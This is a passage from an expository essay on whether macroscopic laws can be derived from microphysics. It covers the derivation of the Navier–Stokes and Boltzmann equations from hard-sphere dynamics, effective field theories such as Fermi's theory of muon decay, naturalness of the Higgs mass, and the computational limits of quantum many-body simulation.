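Here u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ρ the density and μ the viscosity, which measures the friction between neighbouring layers moving at different speeds. The left side is mass times acceleration for a small volume of fluid, and the right side is the force on it from pressure and friction. Without the friction term, this is the Euler equation.

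The predicted flow depends on the shape of the walls, the forces from outside and the fluid's molecules, but the molecules affect it only through ρ and μ. Very different fluids can therefore flow alike. The ratio μ/ρ is about fifteen times larger for air than for water, so air passing a ball at 15 metres per second forms the same pattern as water passing it at 1 metre per second.

Two dilute gases of hard spheres can have the same density and viscosity even though their spheres differ in mass and size. The viscosity of such a gas is proportional to √(mT)/d², where m is the mass of a sphere, d its diameter and T the temperature. Spheres four times as heavy and √2 times as wide therefore give the same viscosity at the same temperature. With a quarter as many spheres per unit volume, the density is also the same, so the equation predicts the same flow. The gases still differ in other ways, such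 as the speed of sound, which is half as high in the gas with heavier spheres. The equation ignores sound because it keeps the density constant. Equations for compressible flow need more information, such as how pressure depends on density and temperature.

### From collisions to Boltzmann's equation

Imagine N hard spheres of diameter ε that move in straight lines and bounce off each other without losing energy. Their exact state takes 6N numbers. In 1872 Ludwig Boltzmann described such a gas with a single function f(t, x, v), the density of particles at position x with velocity v at time t. His equation is

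∂f/∂t + v·∇f = α ∫∫ [f(v′)f(w′) − f(v)f(w)] ((v − w)·ω)₊ dω dw

The left side describes particles drifting from place to place. On the right, the first product counts collisions that give a particle velocity v, and the second counts collisions that change a particle's velocity from v. The other particle has velocity w, the primes mark the velocities before the first kind of collision, and ω is the direction of the line between the two centres. The factor ((v − w)·ω)₊ gives the rate at which such pairs meet, and α = Nε² sets the overall collision rate.

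To derive the Boltzmann equation from Newton's laws, one starts with a probability distribution for all N spheres and averages over all but one of them. The resulting equation is exact, but it can't be solved on its own because its collision term contains the joint distribution of two spheres. The equation for two spheres contains the distribution of three, and so on up to N. Boltzmann ended this chain by assuming that two spheres about to collide are statistically independent, so their joint distribution is the product f(v)f(w). Physicists call this assumption molecular chaos.

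The assumption cannot be exactly true. After two spheres collide, their velocities are correlated, and they may meet again, perhaps after hitting others. Harold Grad identified a limit in which the assumption could become true: N goes to infinity and ε to zero while Nε² stays fixed. Each sphere then keeps the same average number of collisions per unit of time, but the spheres fill a vanishing share of the space. For example, if Nε² = 1, a trillion spheres in a box of side 1 each have a diameter of one millionth and together fill about half a millionth of the box.

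Molecular chaos also introduces a direction of time. Newton's laws work equally well backwards, but under Boltzmann's equation the entropy of a gas never falls. Josef Loschmidt objected in 1876 that if one reversed every velocity, the gas would retrace its path and its entropy would fall. But Boltzmann assumes that the spheres' velocities are independent before they collide, though not afterwards. In the reversed gas, approaching spheres have exactly the velocities needed to undo their earlier collisions, so this assumption fails.

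### From short times to long ones

In 1975 Oscar Lanford proved that if hard spheres start out almost independent, Boltzmann's equation follows from Newton's laws in Grad's limit. But his proof covers only a fraction of the average time between a sphere's collisions, which in ordinary air is less than a billionth of a second. Lanford wrote the distribution as a sum over possible collision histories. His bound on the terms with m collisions grows like (Ct)^m, where C is a constant and t is the elapsed time, so he could prove convergence only for small t. Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues explain in *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics* (2026) that this kind of estimate ignores how gains and losses cancel. It treats the equation roughly like df/dt = f², whose solutions become infinite after a finite time.

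Deng, Hani and Ma (2024), in *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics*, removed this limit. They assume that Boltzmann's equation has a solution up to some time, however long, and that this solution falls off at high speeds at least as fast as a bell curve. They also assume that the initial distribution is fairly smooth and that the spheres start out almost independent. They then prove that the spheres stay almost independent throughout that time. The joint distribution of any s spheres stays within ε^θ of the product of s copies of f, where θ is a positive constant and s can be as large as log(1/ε).

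They divide the time into short layers and record the collisions through which correlations pass from one layer to the next. Each record is a diagram, which they call a molecule, in which a repeated encounter appears as a closed loop. Repeated encounters are rare because a sphere has to hit a tiny target, so a loop can contribute a small factor, a power of ε. But the number of diagrams grows very quickly, so one small factor per diagram is not enough. The main new tool is an algorithm that cuts each diagram into pieces of one or two collisions, in an order that yields enough small factors to outweigh the number of diagrams.

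Small groups of spheres that collide repeatedly are especially hard to handle, because only the first repeated collision yields a small factor. For these groups, the proof uses an earlier theorem that q spheres in open space can collide only a limited number of times.

The 2024 theorem applies to spheres in open space, where, as Kenig notes, they eventually spread out and stop colliding. The theorem is therefore not enough to describe a flowing gas. In 2025 the same three mathematicians extended the result to a periodic box, in which a sphere that leaves through one side re-enters through the opposite side, and connected it to existing work on the equations of flow. Deng received a Fields Medal in 2026, partly for this research.

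### From Boltzmann's equation to flow

The next step is to multiply Boltzmann's equation by 1, v or |v|² and integrate over all velocities. The right side becomes zero in each case because collisions conserve the number of particles, their momentum and their energy. The results are conservation laws for the density ρ, the mean velocity u and the energy.

These laws are still incomplete, because the flow of momentum and energy depends on the whole of f. Another assumption closes them: collisions are so frequent that they bring the gas close to equilibrium at each place before it has moved far. The velocities there then follow a bell curve,

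f = ρ/(2πT)^(3/2) × exp(−|v − u|²/2T)

in units that make the mass of a particle and Boltzmann's constant equal to 1. Only ρ, u and T remain, and putting this formula into the conservation laws gives the Euler equations with a pressure of p = ρT.

Viscosity in a gas comes from small departures from the bell curve of particle velocities. Pulvirenti and Simonella (2026), in *Some Considerations on the Fluid-Dynamical Limit of Particle Systems*, point out that it vanishes if the collision rate goes to infinity and nothing else changes. Keeping it requires following the gas for much longer and rescaling its velocities, which leads to the Navier–Stokes equation for constant density.

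The two steps fit together only if Boltzmann's equation holds for longer and longer times as the collision rate α rises, which Lanford's theorem does not show. The new proof allows α to rise, but only about as fast as log log(1/ε). Ignoring constants, this is about 3 when ε is 10⁻¹⁰, and reaching 10 would require an ε of about 10⁻⁹⁵⁶⁶. A molecule crossing a room collides millions of times. The theorem therefore establishes that the flow equations follow in a limit, but it gives no useful error estimate for real air, which obeys them far better than the proof can guarantee.

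### Liquids, real molecules and infinite speeds

In *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"*, the philosopher of science Shan Gao (2025) denies that this solves Hilbert's problem. He argues that the spheres fill a vanishing share of space, so the proof describes a thin gas, not a dense fluid. He adds that frequent repeated collisions in a dense fluid would destroy molecular chaos. Both points are right about liquids. Molecules take up less than a thousandth of the space in air but more than a third in water. However, Deng, Hani and Ma claim a solution only for a rarefied gas of hard spheres, and gases are fluids too. Gao also suspects that raising the collision rate undermines the first step of the proof. It does not, because α rises so slowly that the filled share of space, about αε, still goes to zero.

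Pulvirenti and Simonella describe a second derivation of the Euler equations, which they associate with Charles Morrey. It skips Boltzmann's equation and keeps Nε³ fixed, so that each particle always has close neighbours. The conservation laws again follow from Newton's laws. If one assumes that each small region is in thermal equilibrium, the equations close, with a pressure that depends on the forces between the particles. In the derivation through Boltzmann's equation, the pressure is ρT whatever the forces are. The two derivations therefore give different versions of the Euler equations, and only the second version can describe a liquid such as water. Nobody has proved the equilibrium assumption for particles that obey Newton's laws alone, although in 1993 Stefano Olla, Srinivasa Varadhan and Horng-Tzer Yau proved it for particles with a little random noise added to their motion.

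There has been more progress on the shape of the molecules. Deng, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from dynamics of short-range potentials*, replace hard spheres with particles that repel one another smoothly at short range. A collision then takes time, so a third particle can join it, and a few particles may collide any number of times. They treat such a cluster as a single event and track in detail only how the particles enter and leave it. Deng, Jiang and Wu also describe a preprint that the AI company OpenAI released in October 2026, which allows partly attractive forces but gives no rate of convergence. In early 2026 Bodineau and colleagues still described the problem for forces with unlimited range as fully open.

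Changing the force between particles alters every particle's path, but Boltzmann's equation keeps its form. Only the function that gives the rate of each kind of collision changes, much as only the speed of sound changes from crystal to crystal.

All these theorems use classical particles. Mathematicians have also derived the Euler equations for quantum particles with short-range forces, but they had to assume some technical conditions on the dynamics. The pressure in the equations they derived depends on the forces between the particles.

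The theorems also assume smooth solutions, which rules out shock waves. Solutions to the flow equations may not stay smooth, even when the fluid starts at rest. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof, found by the company's AI system, that a smooth force can drive a fluid from rest to infinite speed in a finite time. In the proof, a vortex shrinks and spins ever faster while its total energy stays finite. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explained that the result has no immediate practical consequences because real fluids consist of molecules.

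Whether the flow equations allow a vortex to reach infinite speed matters for their independence from microphysics. They would stop applying to a real vortex long before its speed became infinite. Either its speed would approach that of sound, so the density could no longer stay constant, or the vortex would become so narrow that molecules crossed it without colliding. The Navier–Stokes equation contains neither the speed of sound nor the distance between collisions, so someone who knew only ρ and μ could calculate the flow but could not tell where the calculation stops being reliable.

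### Do derivations assume their conclusions?

Leggett complains that physicists who derive Ohm's law choose their assumptions to get a result they already know. In other passages that Drossel quotes, he calls the usual derivations in solid-state physics "almost all bogus" and says that genuine ones are impossible in principle. He thinks advances come from models at an intermediate or large scale, such as the Ising model, and that these models are logically independent of microphysics. If a microscopic calculation suggests a new model, he distrusts the calculation until he can see the result in terms of the model.

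The history of fluids supports Leggett about discovery. Physicists had the Navier–Stokes equation decades before Boltzmann's, and Boltzmann's for a century before Lanford's proof. Leggett also says that physicists can practically never justify their auxiliary assumptions, but here they have. Boltzmann assumed independence before every collision, whereas Deng, Hani and Ma assume it only at the start and prove the rest. Their theorem has explicit conditions, so it should be no surprise if a dense gas departs from Boltzmann's equation.

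Drossel first criticises the assumption about the initial state. She argues that such derivations only move randomness back into that state, where it is easy to overlook. In a truly deterministic world, the gas would have one exact initial state, and our ignorance of it would make no difference. She infers that the infinite precision of the microscopic equations has no empirical support.

One reply is that every derivation needs initial conditions as well as laws. Nobody can predict an eclipse from Newton's laws without knowing where the moon is. The initial positions and velocities of particles are facts about particles, so using them brings in nothing from a higher level.

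Another reply is that a single deterministic gas will also follow Boltzmann's equation if its initial state is typical. The theorem implies that, as N grows, nearly all initial states, weighted by the starting distribution, lead to particle counts close to Boltzmann's prediction. Lanford had already given conditions for an initial state to be typical.

Part of Drossel's objection still stands. Newton's laws also allow exceptional states, such as Loschmidt's reversed gas. They do not explain why real gases start in typical states or supply the weighting that makes the exceptions rare. So the laws for the particles are not enough to derive the flow equations. But the derivation only needs an added fact about the particles' initial state, which is no reason to think that a higher-level law is involved.

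Drossel's next example is the Born–Oppenheimer approximation, also used for crystals, which calculates the electrons' energy for fixed nuclei. She calls this a mixture of quantum and classical theory because it gives the nuclei definite positions. This criticism is weaker, because physicists can afterwards treat the nuclei as quantum particles too, as they do when they calculate the inversion of ammonia. The errors depend on the ratio of the electron's mass to that of the nucleus, which is 1/1,836 for hydrogen and about 1/22,000 for carbon. Since this ratio is small and known, and physicists can calculate corrections, the approximation is quite different from an assumption chosen to give the right answer.

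A related but harder problem is that the Hamiltonian alone does not determine which substance is present. Ethanol and dimethyl ether are different substances, but they consist of the same nuclei and electrons, so they have the same Hamiltonian. The quantum state has to determine which one is present, but quantum mechanics also allows states that combine both.

This leads to the measurement problem, which Drossel and Leggett both consider decisive. The Schrödinger equation is linear, so if two starting states evolve into two different outcomes, a superposition of those states evolves into a superposition of the outcomes. Applied to large objects, the equation predicts superpositions of different positions, but people always find such objects in one place. The usual reply is *decoherence*. Air molecules and light constantly collide with a large object and become correlated with its position,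 which very quickly makes any interference between different positions unobservable. Drossel accepts this but objects that the calculation still contains all the outcomes, whereas only one occurs each time.

Drossel is right that decoherence alone does not select an outcome. This leaves a gap in the derivation of the flow equations, since the theorems about hard spheres assume particles with definite positions. But the unsolved measurement problem is not yet a case for strong emergence, because it does not favour solutions that involve strong emergence over those that do not. In the many-worlds interpretation, which Drossel rejects because it gives up a single objective history, the Schrödinger equation is complete and every outcome occurs. In collapse theories, an extra term in the microscopic law selects one outcome. Drossel and Ellis have proposed instead that the large-scale surroundings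 bring about the collapse. Only a proposal like theirs would make the higher level independent in the strong causal sense.

Drossel also argues that the known microscopic laws are not exact and that tiny errors could grow until they spoil any prediction about a large system. Such errors do grow in a gas, where a slight change in one collision soon alters the path of nearly every particle. But the averages can still remain stable, and the theorems about different short-range forces show how. Deriving a law for the density and velocity of the gas does not require full accuracy about each particle.

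### When averaging fails

The derivation of the flow equations relies on averages, which work because a small region of gas looks much the same throughout. Many solids are not uniform in this way. In *A Middle Way* (2021), Batterman considers composite materials, such as a mixture of a conductor and an insulator. How well the mixture conducts depends on the share of each material and on whether the conducting parts connect.

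Consider, as a simple example, a block made of thin alternating sheets, half with a conductivity of 1 and half with 0.01. A current along the sheets can flow through the good conductor all the way, so the conductivity of the block is the average, 0.505. A current across the sheets has to pass through every poor layer, so one averages the resistances instead, which gives a conductivity of about 0.02. The conductivity therefore differs by a factor of about 25 between the two directions, although the materials and their proportions are the same.

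For irregular mixtures, researchers describe the structure at an intermediate scale, much larger than atoms but much smaller than the whole sample. They take a volume big enough to be representative and measure how the components are distributed in it. This is like throwing darts at an image of the material and recording where they land. They use these statistics to calculate effective values, such as a single conductivity for the whole sample. Batterman thinks these values describe a fictitious uniform material that behaves like the real one. Franklin and Robertson see no need to call it fictitious, since the values capture a real pattern in the material.

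They agree with him that nobody could get these results simply by calculating from atoms, and that the intermediate structure often gives the best explanation. They think this refutes reductionism as a research method, the idea that the best way to study a thing is always to study its smallest parts. They think it also casts doubt on Nagel's simple model of derivation, but doesn't rule out a more sophisticated derivation that includes the intermediate structure.

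The layered block supports them. Its two conductivities follow from the conductivity of each material and the arrangement of the sheets, and the positions of the atoms fix that arrangement. Averaging over the whole block would discard information that the microscopic description contains. Batterman's point about method still holds, because a list of atomic positions does not show which features of the arrangement matter. The derivation of the flow equations also passed through a middle level, Boltzmann's equation, which describes a gas on a scale between single collisions and visible currents. Mathematicians have not yet derived the flow equations from Newton's laws without it.

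## Particle physics as a chain of effective theories

The Schrödinger equation that Laughlin and Pines call the Theory of Everything is an approximation that holds for electrons and nuclei at low energies. The Standard Model, the theory of all known particles and forces except gravity, is more fundamental, and most physicists expect that it too approximates a deeper theory. Particle physicists have a general method for deriving one theory in this chain from a more fundamental one, and the method also gives the size of the error.

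### Muon decay without the W boson

The muon is a heavier relative of the electron, with a mass of 0.106 GeV. A GeV is a billion electronvolts (particle physicists state masses as energies, and a proton's is 0.94 GeV). After about 2.2 microseconds, on average, the muon decays into an electron and two neutrinos. In the theory Enrico Fermi proposed in the 1930s for similar decays, all four particles meet at a single point, and one constant, G, sets the strength of the interaction. Physicists calculate G from the muon's lifetime, which gives about 1.17 × 10⁻⁵ GeV⁻², and can then use it to predict other processes.

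The Standard Model adds an intermediate step. The muon turns into a neutrino by emitting a W boson, which then turns into the electron and the other neutrino. The W has a mass M of about 80 GeV, so a muon cannot supply the energy to make a real one, but quantum theory allows a W to contribute as a very brief intermediate. Its contribution to the amplitude, the number whose square gives the probability of the decay, is proportional to

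g²/(M² − q²) = (g²/M²)(1 + q²/M² + q⁴/M⁴ + …)

Here g is the strength with which the W interacts with other particles, and q measures the energy and momentum the W carries, which in this decay cannot exceed the muon's mass. The leading term does not contain q, so it describes an interaction at a single point, as in Fermi's theory, with G = √2g²/(8M²). The next term is at most (0.106/80)² times the leading one, or about two parts in a million. Averaged over the ways the particles can share the energy, it changes the decay rate by about one part in a million, which is roughly the uncertainty of the best measurement of the lifetime.

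The derivation also shows that G depends only on the ratio g/M, so doubling both g and M would change the muon's lifetime by less than one part in a million. Given G, the separate values of g and M are almost irrelevant, like the individual springs in a crystal once one knows its stiffness and density. But G itself depends strongly on M. If M doubled and g stayed the same, the muon would live 16 times longer.

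Unlike the Navier–Stokes equation, Fermi's theory can be used to estimate roughly where it fails. The probability it predicts for a neutrino scattering off an electron rises with energy and would exceed 1 at several hundred GeV. The theory actually fails at lower energies, as collisions approach the energy needed to make a W boson, which the European laboratory CERN first produced in 1983.

### The decoupling theorem

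The general version of this procedure is called integrating out. Calculations in quantum field theory sum over every configuration of every field. One can sum over the configurations of the heavy field first and expand the result in powers of E/M, where E is the energy of the experiment. This leaves a Lagrangian, the formula that specifies a theory's particles and interactions, for the light fields alone. Crowther explains that a term of dimension d, counted in powers of energy, has effects proportional to (E/M)^(d−4), where the 4 comes from the four dimensions of spacetime. Fermi's interaction has d = 6, so its effects weaken as (E/M)² when E falls.

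Terms with d greater than 4 are *non-renormalisable*. In a renormalisable theory, physicists can remove the infinities that arise in calculations by measuring a fixed number of quantities. Each non-renormalisable term brings new infinities, and removing them all would take an unlimited number of measurements. This causes few problems at low energies, because only the first few terms are large enough to matter.

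In 1975 Thomas Appelquist and James Carazzone proved the decoupling theorem. As McKenzie describes, they studied massless force fields that interact with heavy matter particles. At energies E far below the heavy mass M, a theory without the heavy particles still gives the right predictions if its parameters are adjusted, with errors that shrink as a power of E/M. *Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics* (2019) adds that the adjustments to the couplings typically depend only on the logarithm of M.

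Heavy particles therefore still have some effect when they decouple. Crowther gives the example of the top quark, the heaviest known particle, which slightly affects the mass of the proton. But a physicist who studies hydrogen can ignore the top quark, because the measured mass of the proton already includes its effect.

*Quantum Corrections in the Resonance Chiral Theory* lists three conditions for the theorem: the full theory must be renormalisable, have no spontaneously broken symmetry, and have no chiral fermions, which are matter particles whose left-handed and right-handed forms interact differently. The theory of the weak force, which the W carries, does not meet the last two.

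This may be why physicists disagree about whether Fermi's theory is an example of decoupling. *Higgs Effective Field Theories* (2016) lists it as one, but *Indirect CP-Violation in the Neutral Kaon System Beyond Leading Logarithms* calls the weak interaction a prominent exception, partly because removing the W leaves a non-renormalisable interaction. The effects of the W do shrink as M grows at fixed g, but one cannot absorb them into the other parameters of the low-energy theory, because nothing else in that theory makes a muon decay. The top quark is a clearer exception. It gets its mass from its interaction with the Higgs field, so a heavier top quark would interact more strongly, and some of its low-energy effects would grow. Physicists used these effects to estimate its mass before Fermilab discovered it in 1995.

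### Is there a bottom?

One can repeat the procedure for each heavy particle. *Reductionism, Emergence, and Effective Field Theories* (Castellani 2000) describes an extreme version of this picture, taken from the physicist Howard Georgi, in which the mass of every particle marks a boundary between two theories. The parameters of the two theories must match so that both make the same predictions just below the boundary.

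Some links in the chain are harder to follow than the one from the W boson to Fermi's theory. At low energies, pions, protons and neutrons replace quarks and gluons as the useful particles. Crowther points out that as the energy falls, the force between quarks becomes too strong for the usual approximations to work, and that physicists had to learn from experiments which particles to use.

In 1993 the historians and philosophers of physics Tian Yu Cao and Silvan Schweber drew radical conclusions from this picture. They argued that physics consists of an endless tower of theories, each with its own entities and laws, and that none is the foundation of the rest. They also said that nobody can infer the complexity of a lower-energy layer from a higher-energy one without experimental input.

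Castellani replies that the method implies none of this. The theory beneath the Standard Model might be another effective theory, a final theory or something that is not a field theory at all. The matching rules also let physicists reconstruct a low-energy theory from a deeper one, at least in principle. Schweber himself accepted that someone with a complete theory at the shortest distances could systematically work out the theories at longer ones. *On the eve of the LHC* (2008) quotes the physicist Gian Giudice, who calls effective field theories "a powerful realization of the reductionist approach".

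*Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization* (Butterfield 2014) agrees that people need experiments and creativity to find the connections between theories, but still counts the results as derivations. James Clerk Maxwell, for instance, identified light with electromagnetic waves after noticing that their speeds matched. The philosopher Jonathan Bain argued that an effective theory cannot be part of the deeper theory because its dynamical laws are different. Butterfield replies that a close approximation is enough, as with Galileo's law and Newton's theory. Fermi's theory follows from the Standard Model to within a few parts in a million.

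Nobody knows whether the tower of effective theories is finite. Butterfield thinks it probably is, because quantum field theory itself is likely to fail at the energies where gravity becomes important. Crowther thinks that anyone who keeps strictly to quantum field theory should expect an endless tower, but she recommends treating the whole framework as effective and staying neutral about what lies beyond it.

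### Why renormalisable theories work

Most conceivable interactions are non-renormalisable, yet the Standard Model contains only renormalisable ones, and some of its predictions are accurate to about one part in a trillion. Until about 1970, physicists required any acceptable theory to be renormalisable, so it seemed lucky that theories meeting this requirement also described the world. *Renormalization for Philosophers* (Butterfield and Bouatta 2013) sets out the now-standard explanation. Any non-renormalisable interactions that occur at very high energies have insignificant effects at the energies experiments can reach, so low-energy physics should look renormalisable whether or not such interactions exist.

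The philosopher Laura Ruetsche questions this explanation in *A Problem of Scale* (2025). The best-known technical support for the explanation comes from Joseph Polchinski, who in 1984 studied a simple kind of field. He lowered the maximum energy Λ that the theory covers and adjusted the Lagrangian to keep the low-energy predictions the same. Within limits, almost any starting Lagrangian came close to one with just three terms, all renormalisable.

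Ruetsche thinks this suppression may result mostly from a choice made for convenience. A constant like G has units, which physicists usually remove by multiplying it by a power of Λ, in this case giving GΛ². If Λ falls from 10 GeV to 0.1 GeV, this number becomes 10,000 times smaller, even if G itself has not changed. Multiplying G by the square of some fixed energy would also remove the units, and then the number would not shrink. Stretching the low-energy theory back over the original range of energies before comparing it with the original theory produces the same suppression. Ruetsche accepts this step for finding critical exponents, but she sees no clear reason for it when the question is only which low-energy theory gives the right predictions.

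A defender could avoid the problem with units by talking about experiments, as Butterfield does when he states the explanation in terms of the probabilities of physical processes. The amplitude for a neutrino to scatter off an electron through Fermi's interaction is proportional to GE², where E is the energy of the collision. If E falls tenfold, the amplitude falls a hundredfold, whatever the convention for the couplings. Ruetsche's objection therefore weakens a common way of presenting the explanation more than the explanation itself.

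Her other objection is that the argument suggests effective theories should be renormalisable, but two standard examples, Fermi's theory and the low-energy theory of pions, are not. Fermi's theory is fairly simple to reconcile with the argument, because a non-renormalisable interaction is weak at low energy but people can still detect it if no stronger interaction has the same effect.

Pions are a harder case, because a broken symmetry leaves them with only non-renormalisable interactions. Polchinski's result also assumes that the starting theory is close to one without interactions, but quarks interact strongly at low energies. The explanation seems sound only where interactions are weak and the symmetries allow renormalisable terms.

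### The vacuum as a medium

Laughlin and Pines use renormalisability to argue that the Standard Model might describe a protectorate. They point out that ordinary matter also becomes renormalisable at low energies, both in stable phases such as superconductors and at *quantum critical points*, which are certain phase transitions at zero temperature. Other features of the Standard Model have laboratory counterparts. The Higgs mechanism, which gives the W its mass, is superconductivity with some technical changes, and fractional quantum Hall liquids contain forces similar to those between elementary particles. Electrons and quarks might therefore, like phonons, be disturbances of an underlying medium.

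Laughlin and Pines do not claim to know that this is true, but they say that if it is, the experiments available might not be able to reveal the medium's laws, just as one cannot infer the atomic structure of a solid from long-wavelength sound. Crowther reports a related argument by the physicist David Gross that any local theory with the gauge symmetry we observe will look like the Standard Model at low enough energies, so we can learn little about the underlying physics from the Standard Model's success.

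This is a claim about what people can find out, and it does not imply that low-energy laws cannot be derived. Physicists can calculate the low-energy constant G from the high-energy parameters g and M, but they cannot recover g and M from G alone, because many pairs of values give the same G. Crowther uses this kind of underdetermination to define the autonomy of low-energy theories.

The claim about knowledge is also too strong if it means that low-energy experiments reveal nothing about microphysics. Even in a crystal, sound departs slightly from the simple law, and a precise enough measurement of the departure would reveal the spacing of the atoms.

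Physicists have already learned about deeper laws in this way. Before anyone had produced a W, they combined G with other measurements at lower energies to predict its mass, roughly 80 GeV. Experimenters now watch large tanks of water for signs of proton decay. They have seen none, so protons live for more than about 10³⁴ years on average. This rules out some theories of physics at around 10¹⁵ GeV, tens of billions of times the energy of collisions at CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

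### The Higgs mass and the cosmological constant

Heavy particles can change the parameters of a low-energy theory, but most parameters change only modestly. Quantum corrections up to the Planck energy (about 10¹⁹ GeV, where physicists expect gravity to need a quantum theory) change the electron's mass by only about 18 per cent. The correction is proportional to the mass itself, because a massless electron would have an extra symmetry that keeps it massless.

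Nothing in the Standard Model protects the Higgs boson like this. If the corrections extend up to an energy Λ, the square of its mass is roughly

m² = m₀² + cΛ²

where m₀² is a parameter of the high-energy theory and c is a few hundredths in size. The measured mass is 125 GeV, so m² is about 1.6 × 10⁴ GeV². If Λ is the Planck energy, each term on the right is more than 10³⁶ GeV², and they have to cancel to about 32 digits. A change in the thirtieth digit of either term would swamp the measured value. It would also alter the mass of the W, and with it the lifetime of the muon.

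The cosmological constant, which measures the energy of empty space, is a more extreme case, because the corrections grow as Λ⁴. With Λ at the Planck energy, they exceed the observed value by about 120 powers of ten. The estimated contribution from electrons alone is too large by more than 30 powers of ten, so the problem does not depend on speculation about the Planck energy.

Physicists call a parameter *natural* if it does not need such a delicate cancellation. *Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics* defends naturalness as a reasonable expectation and connects it with the insulation of low energies from high ones. Many physicists expected new particles at around 1,000 GeV whose effects would cancel most of the corrections to the Higgs mass, but the Large Hadron Collider has so far found none.

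Others think there is nothing to explain. Nobody can measure m₀² and the correction separately, and their sizes depend on the method of calculation. Nobody knows how probable different values of m₀² are, so it is unclear why the cancellation should count as unlikely. The dependence on method is only a partial objection, because a real particle of very large mass M that interacts with the Higgs would contribute a term proportional to M² in any method, although no one has shown that such a particle exists.

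*Deriving Ontological Statements from the Unnatural Higgs Mass* (2024) reports that the philosopher Porter Williams treats the Higgs mass as a counterexample to Cao and Schweber's nearly autonomous layers. The paper goes further and denies that anyone can establish real autonomy between them. That denial overlooks conditional irrelevance, which means that once physicists have measured the Higgs mass, further high-energy detail makes almost no difference to their predictions. The cancellation does threaten counterfactual autonomy, because a tiny change in the high-energy laws would produce a very different low-energy world.

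It is also a problem for the idea that the universe is near a quantum critical point, because a long correlation length requires tuning. If the vacuum were a medium whose spacing corresponded to the Planck energy, the Higgs mass would correspond to a correlation length of about 10¹⁷ spacings. That would require tuning to about one part in 10³⁴, whereas the helium on the Space Shuttle came within about one part in 10⁹ of its transition. Sound needs no tuning because broken symmetry protects it, but nobody has found a similar protection for the Higgs.

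### Weinberg and Anderson

Steven Weinberg, who derived the properties of superconductors from broken symmetry, was also the best-known defender of reductionism in particle physics. Castellani traces his dispute with Anderson, which was partly about money, to the 1960s, when American physicists had to justify the cost of new accelerators. Weinberg and others argued that particle physics deserved support because it came closer to the ultimate laws of nature. Victor Weisskopf distinguished "intensive" research, which looks for fundamental laws, from "extensive" research, which explains phenomena with known laws. Anderson wrote *More Is Different* to oppose the idea that only the search for the basic laws is fundamental.

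The argument resumed in the 1980s over the Superconducting Super Collider, an accelerator estimated in 1987 to cost $4.4 billion. Weinberg supported the project and Anderson opposed it. The biologist Ernst Mayr doubted that the collider would help anyone understand the world between atoms and galaxies. The United States cancelled the project in 1993.

Weinberg argued that if one keeps asking why, like "an unpleasant child", the arrows of explanation converge on a common source at very small scales. Muon decay fits this well. The muon lives for 2.2 microseconds because the Fermi constant G has a certain value, G has that value because of the W boson, and the W gets its mass from the Higgs field. Weinberg called his view objective reductionism because he took the convergence to be a fact about nature, not a research programme. He did not think that knowing the parts of a complex system is enough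 to understand it, and he later dismissed that idea as "petty reductionism".

*On the Topic of Emergence from an Effective Field Theory Perspective* (2019) interprets Anderson as a defender of weak emergence because he accepted reductionism. It suggests that the new concepts he described at each level could simply be more convenient variables, as in an effective theory. Castellani concludes that the two sides agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about what those facts implied for the status of each science.

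Decoupling gives some support to both Anderson and Weinberg. Discovering a new heavy particle at the Super Collider would not have changed any prediction about magnets, because the measured properties of electrons and nuclei already included its effects. This is Anderson's point about relevance. But Fermi's theory follows from the theory of the W boson and not the other way round, so Weinberg's arrows of explanation have a real direction.

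However, some explanations do not follow those arrows down to the smallest things. Water and some magnets would share their critical exponents whatever quarks were made of. Weinberg's own derivation of the flux quantum in superconductors starts from a symmetry of electromagnetism. The reason for that symmetry might well lie at higher energies, but that is a separate question from why lead and tin have the same flux quantum.

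## Materials, proteins and spin models that resist calculation

The derivation of Fermi's theory works because the muon's mass is a tiny fraction of the W boson's. There is no such small ratio for the electrons in a high-temperature superconductor or the atoms in a protein. Deriving their behaviour seems to require solving the Schrödinger equation for all the particles at once, and Laughlin and Pines hold that no computer will ever do this accurately for more than about ten.

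### Fifty spins and 18 petabytes

The simplest quantum object is a spin with two states, up and down. A state of k spins assigns a complex number, called an amplitude, to each of the 2ᵏ patterns of ups and downs. Fifty spins have 2⁵⁰ patterns, about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. At 16 bytes per amplitude, the full list takes up 18 petabytes, and each additional spin doubles that.

The limit for spins is higher than the limit of ten for electrons because an electron can be anywhere in space, while a spin has only two possible states. Using symmetry raises the limit further, but only by a few spins. In 2018 Alexander Wietek and Andreas Läuchli used the symmetries of a lattice to calculate low-energy states of 50 spins exactly.

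The memory argument is therefore right about an arbitrary state, but the states found in nature do not necessarily need as much memory. If 50 spins are independent of one another, two amplitudes per spin are enough, or 100 numbers in all. A longer list is needed only to describe entanglement, the quantum correlations between the spins, and many physical states have little of it.

*Tensor networks* exploit this. In the simplest kind, a matrix product state, each spin in a chain has two D × D matrices, one for up and one for down. Multiplying the matching matrices gives the amplitude of a pattern. With D = 100, a chain of 100 spins takes two million numbers instead of 10³⁰. The required D depends on the entanglement between the two sides of a cut through the chain. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, 2026) summarises proofs about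 chains with a spectral gap, a minimum energy step above the lowest state. In these chains, the entanglement in the lowest state depends on the size of the cut and not on the length of the chain, and algorithms can compute that state in a time that grows only as a power of the length. The claim that no computer can handle more than ten particles is therefore provably false for this class of systems.

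In 1993 Steven White and David Huse used the method to calculate the energy per site of a chain of three-state spins to about twelve digits. It works less well in two dimensions, because a cut across a wider strip is longer, and D usually has to grow exponentially with the width.

*Quantum Monte Carlo* avoids storing the state. It rewrites the quantity to be calculated as an average over a huge number of configurations and samples them at random. If every configuration has a positive weight, the error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of samples, for large systems as well as small ones. In 2006 Massimo Boninsegni, Nikolay Prokof'ev and Boris Svistunov simulated up to 2,048 helium atoms this way. They found that helium turns superfluid at about 2.19 kelvin, within one per cent of the measured temperature. Superfluid helium-4 is one of Laughlin and Pines's protectorates. However,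 the simulation started from a formula for the force between atoms that was itself partly fitted to measurements, rather than from electrons and nuclei.

For electrons, some weights are usually negative and nearly cancel the positive ones. Physicists call this the *sign problem*. If the average sign is 0.01, reaching a given accuracy takes about 10,000 times as many samples as it would if every weight were positive. Doubling the size of the system typically squares the average sign, to 0.0001, which raises the factor to 100 million.

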